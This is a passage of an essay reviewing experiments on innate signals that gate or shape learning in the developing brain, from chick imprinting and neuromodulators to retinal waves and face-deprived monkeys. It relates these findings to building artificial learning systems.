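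Caffeine did not have the same effect on four-day-old chicks, so T3 probably does more than wake them up. Chicks given T3 on their first day were also better at learning a colour-discrimination task on their fourth, so its effects extend beyond imprinting. The hormone carries no information about hens, which makes this a fairly pure case of gating.

T3 may be closer than the hen preference to a signal the learner strictly needs. But Miura and colleagues tested their chicks soon after two hours of training, so the blocked chicks might have imprinted with longer exposure. The sensitive period also depends on what the chick encounters. Bolhuis cites an experiment in which chicks began following an object they could both see and hear as late as ten days after hatching. Imprinting helps close the period, because a chick attached to one object avoids new ones. It can still become attached to a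 new object if kept with it for long enough.

T3 may gate the innate bias as well as the learning. In Miura and colleagues' experiments, one-day-old chicks had a weaker preference for animal-like motion when the drug blocked their supply of T3. Extra T3 on day four seemed to strengthen the preference, but the difference was not statistically reliable. A shared chemical gate would make the two systems less independent than the IMM experiments suggest, but it would not mean that the same cells produce both the bias and the learning.

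### Whether movement and calls improve learning

*Imprintability of Newly Hatched Domestic Chicks on an Artificial Object* reports that movement and sound are the most effective ways to get a chick to approach an object. This doesn't establish that they also help the chick learn, because a chick that approaches more may simply be getting a better look at the object.

Howard Hoffman and colleagues gave movement a larger role, proposing that young birds find it rewarding and come to value the colour and shape that accompany it. In their experiments, a moving object stopped ducklings' distress calls, but a stationary one at first did not. After the ducklings spent time with the moving object, it calmed them even when it was still. If they are right, the innate response to movement works as a teaching signal. However, several experiments have shown that birds can imprint on objects that never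 move, so movement cannot be the only possible teaching signal.

There is better evidence that an attractive feature can improve learning about other features. Chicks saw either a red object or a yellow one of the same shape, then chose between that shape and a new one. Those that had seen the red object had learned more about its shape, probably because their innate liking for red made them pay closer attention. A bias can therefore affect how much a chick learns from an object as well as which object it approaches.

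A hen's call makes visual imprinting more effective, so researchers often play one during training. They then test the chicks in silence to make sure the preference depends on sight. The call may help because it signals a mother, or because it rouses the chick. Half an hour of plain white light, which doesn't signal a mother, also makes imprinting more effective when given before training. The experiment that compared 15 minutes of training with an hour can't show how much the call contributed, because all the chicks heard it.

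The preference for a particular call may need some experience. Mallard ducklings prefer a mallard mother's call before they have ever heard one. But Gilbert Gottlieb found that this preference became less specific if they could not hear their own calls or their siblings' while still in the egg. To maintain it, they had to hear an embryonic call at about four notes a second. The preference therefore doesn't require experience of adults, but it isn't strictly innate, because it depends partly on what the duckling hears.

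If a mother's features made the learning process itself work better, chicks should imprint faster on hens than on boxes. When Bolhuis reviewed the evidence in 1991, nobody had reported this. Some experiments had found that chicks and ducklings needed longer with a stuffed bird than with an artificial object to reach similar scores. A stuffed bird is more complicated than a glowing box, which may explain the extra time.

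### What a chick learns without a hen

Chicks will imprint on almost any conspicuous moving object larger than a matchbox, so the learning system works without its natural target. Ducklings can also learn relations between artificial objects with no parent present. Those that had imprinted on a pair of matching shapes later preferred a new matching pair to a new mismatched pair, while those that had imprinted on a pair of different shapes preferred the mismatched pair.

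In the wild, chicks imprint on their mothers. Johnson and colleagues think the predisposition achieves this simply by orienting the chick towards her, so the IMM learns about her. It does not prevent the chick from learning about anything else. In one experiment, chicks that had already developed a preference for the stuffed fowl still learned the features of the red box when researchers exposed them to it.

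The bias continues to affect behaviour after the first attachment, making an attachment to a fowl harder to reverse than one to a box. Chicks trained with a box shifted their preference towards a stuffed fowl after spending time with it. Chicks that met the fowl first still preferred it after exposure to the box, although the researchers had matched the two objects for attractiveness.

An innate bias can also hide what a chick has learned. Behroozi and colleagues exposed chicks to a red or a blue flickering ball for two days. In a later choice test, the 12 chicks trained with blue scored about 56 for red, and the 12 trained with red scored about 72. The difference was not reliable, and the chicks preferred red overall. The blue group may have learned about the blue ball and still been drawn to red.

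In imprinting, a chick's innate preference for hens influences what it learns but isn't necessary for the learning itself. A chick without this preference could learn to recognise its companion just as well, but the companion might be a box that can't keep it warm or lead it to food. Similarly, a learning system built without an equivalent signal might learn just as well but learn the wrong things.

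But a chick raised with a box still has some of its innate signals: an urge to approach conspicuous things, a preference for slight novelty and a surge of thyroid hormone. The urge to approach may matter a great deal. In one study, chicks that had approached an object during imprinting were later quicker to learn a food-rewarded task that involved it. Chicks that had been exposed to the object without approaching it did no better than chicks that had never seen it. The chicks that didn't approach may have been too frightened or sleepy to learn, so the result doesn't prove that approach was necessary, but it is a reason not to assume that exposure alone is enough.

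Recognising one companion is also a small part of what a chicken learns. A more demanding test of capability would raise chicks with boxes, then measure how long they took to tell hens apart and learn the other skills of living in a flock. If they caught up with ordinary chicks, that would suggest the early bias speeds up this learning but isn't necessary for it, whereas if they never caught up, the bias would be necessary for more than choosing a mother.

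### From a bird's forebrain to the cortex

The comparison with mammals is loose. Johnson and colleagues describe the part of the forebrain containing the IMM as corresponding to mammalian cortex, but researchers still disagree about which regions of a bird's forebrain match which regions of a mammal's. The IMM's ability to learn about a box is therefore weak evidence about how a patch of cortex would learn, or how much help it would need.

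It is also uncertain whether the chick's predisposition comes from below the forebrain. Johnson and colleagues consider the optic tectum likely to be critical. But when researchers compared chicks that preferred an intact fowl with chicks that preferred a scrambled one, they found no difference in tectal activity. The tectum could still be involved, because the method marks recently active cells and could miss a difference in the timing of those cells' signals. The part of the amygdala that Mayer and colleagues studied is another candidate. The IMM experiments show only that the predisposition can survive without the IMM, so it could come from many other parts of the brain.

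Chicks also have an easier task than babies. A chick can walk on its first day and needs to find one large animal that is usually nearby, so a crude bias and an hour or two of learning are enough. A baby can't go to its mother, but the people who carry and feed it put their faces in front of it whether or not it looks for them. The orienting bias might therefore matter less for how often a baby sees faces than for how often a chick sees hens, even if the two biases work in much the same way.

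## Experiments that block or drive signals to the cortex

Thyroid hormone helps open the chick's sensitive period for imprinting but carries no information about hens. Mammals and songbirds have signals that work similarly. Researchers have blocked and driven these signals, which shows cause and effect more directly than recording activity or observing newborns' preferences. Other researchers have altered the activity that reaches the cortex before the senses work.

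The more information these signals carry, the more a builder would have to know to copy them. A signal that only gates plasticity works like an on switch, and a builder could imitate it with little knowledge of the circuit. But if a signal carries specific content that pushes the cortex towards a particular result, the builder would have to know that content.

### Chemicals that permit plasticity

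Cells in the basal forebrain, a group of structures beneath the front of the cortex, release acetylcholine across the cortex, much as the locus coeruleus releases noradrenaline. Both chemicals can make cortical cells respond more strongly to their input. A connection usually strengthens when the cells on both sides are active together, so input that would otherwise have no lasting effect can produce one while these chemicals are present.

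Some of the earliest evidence comes from kittens. Most cells in a kitten's V1 respond to both eyes. If an experimenter closes one eye for a while between about three weeks and three months of age, most of these cells come to respond only to the open eye. Researchers use the size of this shift to measure plasticity.

In *Central core control of developmental plasticity in the kitten visual cortex*, Singer and Rauschecker (1982) tested whether light alone could cause such a shift. They used 15 kittens, four to five weeks old, that had grown up in the dark. They anaesthetised and paralysed each kitten, then showed patterned light to one of its eyes. Six kittens received only the light. Four others also received electrical stimulation of the midbrain reticular formation, a network that helps control wakefulness, and the remaining five received the light with stimulation of the medial thalamus.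 Neither light alone nor stimulation alone changed anything. When the two coincided, V1 shifted markedly towards the eye that had received the light, and many of its cells developed mature responses.

The stimulation seems to have enabled the cortex to change without directing the change, since stimulating either place had much the same effect and the light determined which eye gained. However, the stimulation may have done little more than bring an anaesthetised cortex closer to its waking state. The experiment shows that visual signals can reach the cortex without changing it, but it does not show that an awake kitten's cortex needs anything beyond ordinary wakefulness to change.

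Kasamatsu and Pettigrew had found that closing one eye did not shift V1's responses towards the other eye after they used a toxin to deplete noradrenaline in V1, which suggested that the shift required noradrenaline. But in *Modulation of visual cortical plasticity by acetylcholine and noradrenaline* (1986), Mark Bear and Wolf Singer found that the shift still occurred when they destroyed only the fibres that supply noradrenaline, or only those that supply acetylcholine. When they destroyed both, the shift was much weaker. They concluded that the toxin in the earlier work had also interfered with acetylcholine.

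Each chemical can apparently compensate for the loss of the other. Finding no harm after removing one signal therefore doesn't show that the cortex could manage without any signal of that kind.

### Marking a sound as important

The kitten experiments show that the cortex needs the right conditions to change. Kilgard and Merzenich (1998), in *Cortical map reorganization enabled by nucleus basalis activity*, asked whether a brief pulse of the same kind of signal could single out one sound. In adult rats, they stimulated the nucleus basalis, the part of the basal forebrain that supplies acetylcholine to the cortex. The rats' primary auditory cortex contains a map of pitch, with cells tuned to low notes at one end and high notes at the other.

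In *Nucleus basalis activity enables spatial and temporal plasticity in rat auditory cortex* (Kilgard, 1998), researchers placed an electrode in the nucleus basalis of each of 21 rats. While the rats were awake and free to move, they heard a tone every 8 to 40 seconds, paired with a fifth of a second of stimulation. They received 300 to 500 pairings a day for 20 to 25 days, less than an hour of stimulation in total. The current was too weak to make a rat stop grooming or wake up. A day after the last session, the researchers recorded from 70 to 110 places in each rat's auditory cortex. They did not know which tone the rat had heard.

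In one rat that had heard a 9 kHz tone, 20 recording sites were tuned to frequencies near 9 kHz, compared with 6 in a similar map from an untrained rat. Almost half of its auditory cortex responded to the tone at the volume used in training, compared with less than a quarter in the untrained rat. As it gained sites near 9 kHz, it lost sites tuned to lower frequencies, with only 4 below 5 kHz compared with 22 in the untrained rat. Some other rats lost sites tuned to high frequencies instead.

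Four of the rats also heard two other tones just as often, but never within eight seconds of the stimulation. These tones had no measurable effect on the map. Kilgard did not test any rats that heard the tones without ever receiving stimulation, so the control isn't perfect. In two more rats, a toxin had destroyed most of the acetylcholine cells in the basal forebrain, and pairing a tone with stimulation did not enlarge the tone's area in their maps. This suggests that the effect depends on acetylcholine and not just on the electric current, although two animals are very few.

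The sound determined how the cortex changed. In a related experiment, Kilgard (1998) used trains of short tones that varied in pitch but repeated at a fixed rate. Cells in this part of a rat's cortex generally can't follow more than about 12 tones a second. After stimulation with trains of 15 tones a second, they could follow faster sequences than before. After trains of 5 a second, they responded much less to fast sequences. The electrical pulse contained no information about pitch or rhythm, so that information must have come from the tones.

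Froemke (2007) describes how pairing a sound with nucleus basalis stimulation changes cortical cells. Within seconds, the sound causes less inhibition in a cell than it normally does. It then causes much more excitation. Both changes are specific to that sound. Over the next few hours, inhibition rises to match the new level of excitation, leaving the cell tuned to a different sound than before. A few minutes of stimulation are enough to start this process, and the cortex completes it without further stimulation.

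Kilgard and Merzenich conclude that the basal forebrain plays an "active instructional role". That seems too strong if it means that the basal forebrain supplies the content of what is learned. It marks certain moments as worth learning from, and a builder could imitate this with a single number that sets how much the system learns from each moment. Choosing those moments is harder. In the experiment, the researchers did this with a timer and an electrode. In an ordinary rat, the nucleus basalis receives input from brain structures involved in emotion and motivation, and its cells respond to new or significant events. Any specific innate knowledge would be in the circuits that identify those events.

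Work with monkeys suggests that attention similarly selects which inputs change the cortex, without electrical stimulation. Recanzone and colleagues gave two groups of monkeys the same sounds and touches, but trained one group to respond to the sounds and the other to the touches. In each group, only the cortical map for the attended sense changed.

But the cortex may not need acetylcholine for every kind of change. Ramanathan (2009) lists many experiments in which damage to the acetylcholine system prevented maps from changing, but also one by Kamke and colleagues in which the auditory map reorganised without it. Ramanathan and colleagues compared two kinds of change in the rat's motor cortex. Without acetylcholine, practising a skilled reaching movement no longer enlarged the forelimb area, but cutting a facial nerve still reorganised the map. Acetylcholine may matter mainly for changes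 that depend on what an animal is trying to do.

All of these rats were adults whose cortex had already organised itself, so the results can't show what an infant's cortex would fail to learn without acetylcholine. Enlarging part of a map also doesn't necessarily make the animal more capable.

### A live tutor and a loudspeaker

Young zebra finches provide a better test of capability, because researchers can compare the song a bird learns to sing with the song it heard. Juvenile males readily copy the song of an adult male they can interact with, but not one they passively hear from a loudspeaker. In *A mesocortical dopamine circuit enables the cultural transmission of vocal behaviour*, Tanaka, Sun and colleagues (2018) traced this difference to dopamine cells in the periaqueductal gray, a midbrain region. These cells send fibres to HVC, a forebrain area that birds need for singing and that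 researchers compare to the motor areas of the mammalian cortex.

The researchers recorded from the periaqueductal gray of juveniles that had grown up without a tutor. Of 22 cells, 18 fired more when an adult male sang in front of the bird. The cells did not respond to a recorded song, a silent male, a female, or a recording played while a female was present. In HVC, a sensor that glows when dopamine binds to it showed that dopamine also rose only when a live bird sang.

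The researchers blocked this signal by using a toxin to destroy the dopamine fibres in HVC when the juveniles were 30 days old, near the start of the period in which they memorise a tutor's song. The birds stayed with a tutor and sang a normal amount but never copied its song. As adults they produced long, simple notes, like those of birds raised alone. The same damage at 45 days, after they had memorised the song but before most of their practice, did not impair copying.

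A reversible version of the experiment narrowed down when the signal matters. Five juveniles each spent 90 minutes with a tutor on five consecutive days while a drug blocked dopamine receptors in HVC. They paid as much attention to the tutor as other juveniles did, but they did not copy its song. Giving the drug just after each session did not prevent copying. Neither did blocking dopamine receptors in two other forebrain areas during the sessions, so the signal seems to matter specifically in HVC.

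The researchers then supplied the signal artificially by making the dopamine fibres sensitive to light and activating them in HVC while a loudspeaker played a song to juvenile birds. These birds copied the song significantly more than juveniles that heard it without the activation. They did not copy it if a drug blocked dopamine in HVC during the activation.

This experiment is close to the ideal test, which would remove an innate signal while supplying the experience by other means. Hearing the right song from the loudspeaker was not enough, because the juveniles also needed dopamine to learn from it. The birds whose dopamine fibres the researchers had destroyed still had not caught up as adults, so this ability seems to require the signal, not just to develop sooner with it.

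Dopamine did not encode the song, though. The dopamine cells' firing did not follow individual notes, varied from one performance to the next, and could continue for hundreds of milliseconds after the tutor stopped. Birds also copied a recording when it was paired with the same artificial signal. Dopamine in HVC therefore gates learning of whatever the bird is hearing, and a builder could easily reproduce that gate.

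The trigger is much more specific. Some circuit has to detect that a live adult is singing nearby, even in a bird that has never had a tutor. The experiment does not show whether juveniles have an innate detector for singers or whether the response depends partly on social experience with other birds. Silencing the periaqueductal gray during tutoring also made juveniles stop turning towards the tutor, so the region may direct attention as well as permit learning.

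Once a juvenile has memorised a song, dopamine seems to play a different role. Kasdin, Duffy and colleagues (2025) measured dopamine in Area X, a deep forebrain region, while young finches developed their songs. It rose when a bird sang a syllable closer to its eventual adult version than its recent attempts, and fell after worse attempts. These changes also predicted how the song would develop. Dopamine in Area X therefore seems to signal how good each attempt was, rather than simply turning learning on. A builder could not produce this signal with a fixed innate rule, because it depends on the bird's own recent attempts.

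### The thalamus as a gate and as part of the algorithm

The thalamus relays signals to the cortex and helps control which ones get through. The thalamic reticular nucleus, a thin sheet of inhibitory cells around the thalamus, can dampen one relay while leaving another open. This is one way the brain can favour one sense or location over another.

A companion to Singer and Rauschecker's experiment tested how losing part of the thalamus affects cortical plasticity. It used five four-week-old kittens raised in the dark. Surgery destroyed the intralaminar nuclei, a group of cells in the middle of the thalamus, on the left side only. It also cut most of the bridge between the two halves of the cortex and closed the right eye. Each kitten then had a damaged thalamus on the left and a normal one on the right, while both cortical hemispheres received signals from the same pair of eyes.

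In the normal hemisphere, most V1 cells came to respond only to the open eye, as expected. In the other hemisphere, most cells continued to respond to both eyes. They also responded more weakly than normal and were less selective for the tilt of a line. Visual experience had not been enough to produce normal development on that side.

The kittens also had trouble with attention. At first they ignored things on the side opposite the damage and turned towards the damaged side when startled. The worst of this faded within weeks, but they still missed an object on the neglected side if another appeared on the other side at the same time. This makes the result harder to interpret, because the lost cells could have permitted plasticity directly, or the kittens could have learned less because they attended less to one half of their view. In either case, the missing signal seems to enable learning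 rather than specify what to see.

Byrnes, however, regards much of what the thalamus does as part of the cortex's own processing. On this view, an experiment that stops the cortex from learning by removing the thalamus has damaged the learning system itself, much as removing a layer of the cortex would.

Randall O'Reilly and colleagues developed one version of this idea in *Deep Predictive Learning in Neocortex and Pulvinar* (2021). They propose that the pulvinar works like a screen on which the cortex compares its predictions with what happens. Many weak connections from higher cortical areas produce a prediction of the next input. About every tenth of a second, a few strong connections from lower areas briefly replace it with the actual input. The change in pulvinar activity between the two represents the error. The pulvinar broadcasts this activity back to the cortex, where each connection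 adjusts in a way that should improve the next prediction.

The researchers built a large simulation of the visual system on this principle and trained it on moving objects without labels. It learned to group the objects by shape in a way that matched people's judgements. The pulvinar supplies a teaching signal in this model, but that signal is just what the animal sees next. A builder would need to reproduce the comparison, but would not need to supply any knowledge about faces or predators. Many machine-learning systems already have a prediction error of this kind.

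The simulation shows that such an arrangement can work, but not that the brain uses it. The pulvinar also carries signals from the superior colliculus to the cortex, so it could be both part of the learning algorithm and a route for innate signals. If researchers destroyed an infant monkey's pulvinar and the monkey never became good at recognising faces, they would therefore not know whether its cortex had lost an innate signal about faces or a general way of learning from mistakes.

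### Waves in the retina

Gates affect how the cortex learns from the world, but much of its wiring forms before there is anything to see. During this time, the retina in several species produces its own activity, in waves of firing that spread slowly from cell to neighbouring cell. According to *A toolbox for navigating and analyzing the spatiotemporal properties of retinal waves*, these waves begin in mice a few days before birth and pass through three stages, each with a different cellular mechanism. During the second stage, roughly the first ten days after birth, waves occur about once a minute, so a mouse produces more than 10,000 before it opens its eyes at about two weeks.

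Retinal waves could help to wire the visual system. Genes first guide fibres from the retina to roughly the right place in the colliculus or thalamus, but each target cell receives fibres from too wide an area. Neighbouring retinal cells then fire together whenever a wave passes. If a target cell keeps the connections that are active together and loses the rest, it ends up with input from one small patch of retina. Waves in the two eyes usually occur at different times, so the same rule sorts the fibres by eye.

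Researchers have tested this with mice that lack the β2 subunit of a receptor for acetylcholine, which passes the second-stage waves from cell to cell in the retina. *The Wiring of Developing Sensory Circuits* reports that removing the subunit from the whole body makes much larger groups of retinal cells fire almost simultaneously, instead of in a clear wave. The visual maps in the colliculus, thalamus and V1 also become less precise, and fibres from the two eyes fail to separate properly.

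These mice lack the β2 subunit in the brain as well as in the retina, so the damage could have another cause. *Rules for Shaping Neural Connections in the Developing Brain* reports an experiment in which researchers removed the subunit only from the retina. Small waves remained, and nearby cells still fired together, but distant cells in the same eye no longer did. The map was normal in the part of the colliculus that receives input from only one eye, but fibres from the two eyes still failed to separate.

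Local coordination within the waves seems to make the map precise, while coordination across a whole eye seems to keep the two eyes' connections separate. The pattern of activity therefore matters as well as its presence, because the wiring was disrupted even when activity was present but its pattern was wrong. The pattern still contains very little information, only which cells are neighbours and which eye they belong to.

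*Retinal waves are unlikely to instruct the formation of eye-specific retinogeniculate projections* disputes that waves provide even this much instruction, and argues that the evidence from mutant mice is less secure than it looks. The paper reports robust retinal waves in both of the β2-mutant strains in use, although earlier reports had found none. If the mice have waves but the fibres from the two eyes still fail to separate, a lack of waves can't be the explanation. The abnormal pattern of those waves still could be, so the finding weakens the claim that the mutants have no waves more than the claim that the pattern matters.

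The mutants' behaviour is also difficult to interpret. They have trouble following moving stripes with their eyes, but this may be due to a defect in the retina rather than the colliculus or cortex failing to learn motion detection from the waves. *The influence of spontaneous and visual activity* found that some retinal ganglion cells, which normally respond to movement in one direction more than others, lose nearly all of this selectivity for horizontal movement in the mutants. Raising mice in the dark does not have this effect. The researchers tested three ways in which waves might produce the selectivity, and none fully explained it.

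Ge and colleagues report in *Retinal waves prime visual motion detection by simulating future optic flow* (2021) that, for a short time before a mouse's eyes open, its retinal waves tend to travel in the direction the world will appear to move when the animal runs forward. When the researchers disrupted this bias over several days, cells in the colliculus developed abnormal responses to the direction of movement. The waves seem to prepare the mouse to see while moving.

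Retinal waves are one of the best examples of an innate signal that contains information about the world outside the animal. But the information is simple, and a builder could supply it without copying the retinal circuit. A camera on a moving robot would provide the same kind of input, and a programmer already knows which pixels are neighbours. *ReWaRD* also found that pretraining on simulated waves can help an artificial network, and that the features that emerged resembled those in V1.

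Waves also help to separate the senses. *Intra-modal plasticity of somatosensory maps during early mouse development*, the doctoral thesis of Aníbal-Martínez, includes a paper on touch and vision in the mouse colliculus. Before birth, circuits for the two senses overlap there, and touching an embryo's whiskers activates both visual and touch areas of the cortex. The responses normally separate around birth. When Guillamón-Vivancos and colleagues blocked the earliest retinal waves, the overlap persisted after birth. They measured delayed separation and some disorder in the visual map, not permanent blindness.

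Amphibians appear to have no retinal waves, so visual systems can develop without them. Tadpoles begin to use their eyes while their visual wiring is still growing, and real images may replace the waves. Mice can't use images this way because their eyes are still closed at that stage.

### Waves in the thalamus

The thalamus generates its own waves of activity, some before any signal arrives from the senses. *Sensory modality-specific wiring of thalamocortical circuits* dates the first uncoordinated activity in mice to between 12 and 14 days after conception. By day 14 the cells fire together in waves that spread between the future relays for touch, hearing and vision. In brain slices, the waves for touch and hearing stop at birth, and those for vision about two days later. Nobody knows whether the timing is the same in an intact animal.

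These waves affect the growth of fibres from the thalamus as well as the strength of connections. The fibres have to reach the cortex at the right time, and the waves change the production of molecules on them that speed up or slow down their growth. In this role, the waves mainly control timing rather than give the cortex something to learn from.

*Prenatal Activity From Thalamic Neurons Governs The Emergence Of Functional Cortical Maps* (Antón-Bolaños et al., 2019) tested whether the cortex needs innate subcortical signals, using the part of the mouse cortex that receives touch from the whiskers. In adults, this area contains a cluster of cells, called a barrel, for each main whisker, and the barrels are arranged in the same rows as the whiskers on the face. The researchers found that columns connecting the thalamus to the cortex already follow this layout in the embryo, before the whiskers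 provide any sensory input.

The cortex's own genetic instructions were not enough to build the map. When the researchers prevented the thalamic waves, cortical circuits became hyperexcitable, the columns and barrels failed to form, and the touch area lacked an orderly map. This effect is much larger than the blurring of visual maps in β2-mutant mice, and it is some of the strongest evidence that a cortical area needs an innate subcortical signal.

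It is less clear what the signal provides. The cortex could learn the layout of the whiskers from the waves, because thalamic cells for neighbouring whiskers would tend to fire together. Alternatively, the cortex may need a certain amount of activity to regulate its excitability, and a hyperexcitable cortex may be unable to form a map from any input. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to restore the normal amount of activity in a scrambled pattern.

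Experiments that change the waves without removing them all suggest that their pattern has some influence. *Prenatal thalamic waves regulate cortical area size prior to sensory processing* blocked waves only in the hearing part of the thalamus. The neighbouring touch part then produced new waves that stayed within its own borders, and the cortical area for the whiskers later became larger than normal. The two senses seem to compete for cortical territory before either one works, and the waves help to set the boundary.

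In *Prenatal tuning of thalamic spontaneous activity patterns regulates somatosensory map resolution* (published in revised form in March 2025), researchers removed the main whiskers of mouse embryos. The smaller whiskers on the upper lip normally have small, poorly defined barrels in the cortex, but in these mice the barrels became more distinct. The researchers attribute this to a change in thalamic activity before birth. The same patch of cortex can therefore form a coarse or a finer map, depending on the signals it receives early.

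Activity does not form every connection in the cortex. Molnár, Luhmann and Kanold (2020) conclude in *Transient cortical circuits match spontaneous and sensory driven activity during development* that the earliest connections form on their own, and that activity from the sense organs reshapes them as soon as the fibres carrying it reach the cortex. Cells of the subplate, a mostly temporary layer beneath the developing cortex, help to combine the two. This fits Byrnes's idea of learning from scratch better than the idea that useful structure in the cortex comes ready-made from the genome.

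### Twitches during sleep

Retinal and thalamic waves begin within the sensory pathways, but a sleeping infant also generates sensory input when its red nucleus and other brainstem circuits make its muscles twitch. Khazipov and colleagues (2004) found that in newborn rats, a twitch triggers a short burst of rhythmic activity in the matching part of the cortical body map, so a hindlimb twitch activates the hindlimb area.

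Twitches are well suited to teaching the layout of a body. They usually move one part at a time, against a quiet background, so it is easy to tell which movement caused which sensation. When an infant rat thrashes while awake, however, many sensations arrive together.

Tiriac and Blumberg (2016) found that a brainstem relay carrying sensation from the forelimb largely blocks feedback from an infant's own waking movements but lets feedback from twitches through. When they used a drug to remove the inhibition in this relay, feedback from waking movements also got through, while the response to twitches did not change. The brainstem thus produces the twitches and also controls which movements the cortex can learn from.

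Nobody has shown what the cortex would fail to learn without twitches. Stopping them for days would probably require depriving an infant of active sleep, which would have many other effects. Cutting the spinal cord makes the cortical bursts less frequent but doesn't stop them, so the cortex and thalamus can produce some of this activity without feedback from the body.

The best evidence that animals can learn from twitches comes from the spinal cord. Petersson and colleagues (2003) altered the touch that young rats felt when their tails twitched during sleep. The rats' withdrawal reflexes, which move the tail away from something painful, changed as expected if the rats were learning from the altered feedback. The timing and the sensation both mattered, so twitches affect these reflexes through more than general arousal.

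If the cortex learns from twitches in the same way, the brainstem supplies very little of what it learns. The brainstem has to activate muscles separately and often, and the rest comes from the body, because the sensation that follows a twitch depends on the limb's shape, weight and joints. An animal with an unusual limb would learn about the limb it has. Some roboticists use a similar method called motor babbling, in which a robot makes small random movements and learns from the results. This works without a description of the red nucleus or of the robot's body.

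## Animals and people who grow up without one of the signals

Blocking a signal for a few days can change a map in the cortex, but this rarely shows what the animal would have been able to do as an adult. Some animals and people have grown up without a signal, or without the thing it normally points to. These losses are different, because a monkey that never sees a face may still have an innate urge to look for one, while a baby without the urge is still surrounded by faces.

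### Monkeys that never saw a face

Sugita (2008) raised infant monkeys without letting them see any face for 6 to 24 months (*Face perception in monkeys reared with no exposure to faces*). When then shown photographs, the monkeys preferred human and monkey faces to other things, and they could tell individual faces of both species apart. For the next month, each monkey saw the faces of only one species. It soon could tell apart only that species' faces, and had marked difficulty regaining the ability with the other species. The monkeys seemed to start with a broad interest in faces, which experience then narrowed.

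Arcaro, Schade and colleagues (2017), in *Seeing faces is necessary for face-patch formation*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They raised three macaques by hand, wearing welders' masks to hide their own faces. The monkeys could hear and smell other monkeys, and they had toys, furry surrogate mothers that moved when the monkeys moved, and several play sessions a day. They were lively and curious, and later joined groups of juveniles without trouble.

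An ordinary macaque has four or five face patches, clusters in the temporal cortex that respond more to faces than to objects. They are not there at birth. *Development of the macaque face-patch system* followed four mother-raised infants, some from the age of 10 days, and found that the patches emerged gradually over several months. By 200 days, every normally raised monkey had them. In monkeys raised without seeing faces, the patches were weak, inconsistent from one scan to the next, or missing.

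The rest of their visual cortex looked normal, with areas for bodies, scenes and hands in the usual places and an ordinary map of the visual field. But the hand areas were larger, averaging 311 cubic millimetres, compared with 202 in normally raised monkeys.

The monkeys also looked freely at photographs, 19 of which contained both prominent faces and hands. All four normally raised monkeys looked longer at the faces, and all three deprived monkeys looked longer at the hands. The deprived monkeys' cortex had learned as well as any other monkey's, but it had learned about hands instead of faces. People had used their hands to feed and play with these monkeys, which had no such experience with faces.

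### Can both results be right?

Arcaro and colleagues doubt that Sugita's result conflicts much with theirs. They point out that in Sugita's own statistics, neither the deprived monkeys' preference for faces nor their ability to tell faces apart was significant, although both were significant in the control monkeys. This weakens Sugita's result but does not reverse it, because the deprived monkeys still looked at faces more on average, and a real effect can easily fail to reach significance in a small group of animals.

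The two tests also gave the monkeys different choices. Sugita paired faces with objects, while the later experiment paired faces with hands. A monkey could have a mild preference for faces over objects and a much stronger, learned preference for hands over both.

Arcaro and colleagues may have tested their monkeys after an innate bias toward faces had faded. To avoid interrupting the deprivation, they showed the monkeys no pictures of faces before 90 days. A macaque's vision matures about four times as fast as a human baby's, so that age is comparable to about one year in a baby. Human babies' tendency to follow faces fades at four to six weeks. Sgadò and colleagues cite an experiment with younger rhesus macaques, three weeks old and also raised without faces, that supports a coarse innate representation of faces. But fading can't explain why Sugita's monkeys still preferred faces when they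 were at least six months old. Those were Japanese macaques, which differ from rhesus macaques in how they respond to other species' faces, so the two species may also differ in how long the bias lasts.

If the bias exists, it must be outside the face patches. Normally raised monkeys looked at faces months before their patches appeared, so something else was directing their eyes. Kobylkov and Vallortigara suggest a separate innate detector, perhaps beneath the cortex, which would survive the loss of the face patches. Arcaro and colleagues think these monkeys had learned that faces are rewarding, which is possible because they had seen faces since birth. Neither experiment recorded from the colliculus, so neither can show that the bias is there.

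A critic could also argue that the cortex has an innate face area that withers if the animal sees no faces. Arcaro and colleagues reply that nobody has found such an area at birth, and that a predisposition that disappears without experience is hard to distinguish from learning. Their argument is good for a cortical area that a monkey uses all its life, but weaker for an orienting bias, which could serve its purpose within a few weeks and then disappear.

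*A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology* (Arcaro and Livingstone, 2024) explains face patches without assuming any face detector. The newborn cortex already contains maps of the visual field, and the part that represents the centre of view responds best to small, curved shapes. Monkeys look straight at faces, so images of faces repeatedly fall on that part of the map, and its cells gradually specialise in them. Scenes fill the edges of view and train a different part. The same process could explain why the cortical area for written words develops in a similar place in most readers, and why people who played a lot of Pokémon as children have an area that responds to its characters.

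However, this explanation requires infants to look at faces often. Arcaro and colleagues attribute this to reward, an interest in moving things and simple visual biases. *Social Origins of Cortical Face Areas* (2018) proposes that infants look at faces because they enjoy interacting with somebody who responds to them. It adds that activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that is active during such interactions, may help to organise the face areas. The masked carers' hands fit this proposal, since the carers used them to respond to the monkeys. But something still has to make a response enjoyable, and in Byrnes's theory the hypothalamus and brainstem do this. The explanation therefore replaces an innate signal about faces with broader ones about reward and movement.

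### Seeing faces years later

Sharma and Livingstone (2025), in *The role of early visual experience on facial expression and identity tuning*, tested three monkeys that had been raised without seeing faces and had then seen them for two, three and five years respectively. The monkeys with two and three years of exposure still looked more at hands than at faces, but the one with five years no longer did. In all three, cells in the temporal cortex responded to a mixture of faces and hands. The researchers could use the activity of these cells in normally raised monkeys to work out which of 18 monkeys was in a picture, regardless of whether its expression was threatening or neutral, but they could not do this with the deprived monkeys.

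A later abstract by Sharma and colleagues reports that deprived monkeys do develop face-selective cells and a habit of looking at faces after years of exposure. However, the mixed responses to faces and hands remained, and the cells were still poorly tuned to identity, expression and viewpoint.

More experience later in life made up for some of the loss but not all of it, as one would expect if part of the learning has to happen by a certain age. The monkeys only looked at pictures during the recordings, so the results don't show how well they recognise each other in daily life. The results also don't show what would happen to a monkey that lacked the innate bias but lived among faces. Such a monkey might develop normally if it saw its mother's face for much of the day.

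### People born blind

People born blind never use a visual bias towards faces. They still learn to talk, reason and understand other people, so this bias can't be necessary for general intelligence, at least in a child who can hear. Speech, touch and warmth can all direct a blind baby towards people.

Their visual cortex also develops some of its usual organisation. *Development of visual category selectivity in ventral visual cortex* (2017) describes scans of 14 people blind from birth as they listened to sounds related to faces, bodies, scenes and objects. Their ventral temporal cortex was selective for categories, as it is in sighted people. In *Sound-encoded faces activate the left fusiform face area in the early blind*, participants used a device that turns simple drawings into sound. In every participant, a region that sighted people use for faces responded more to faces than to houses.

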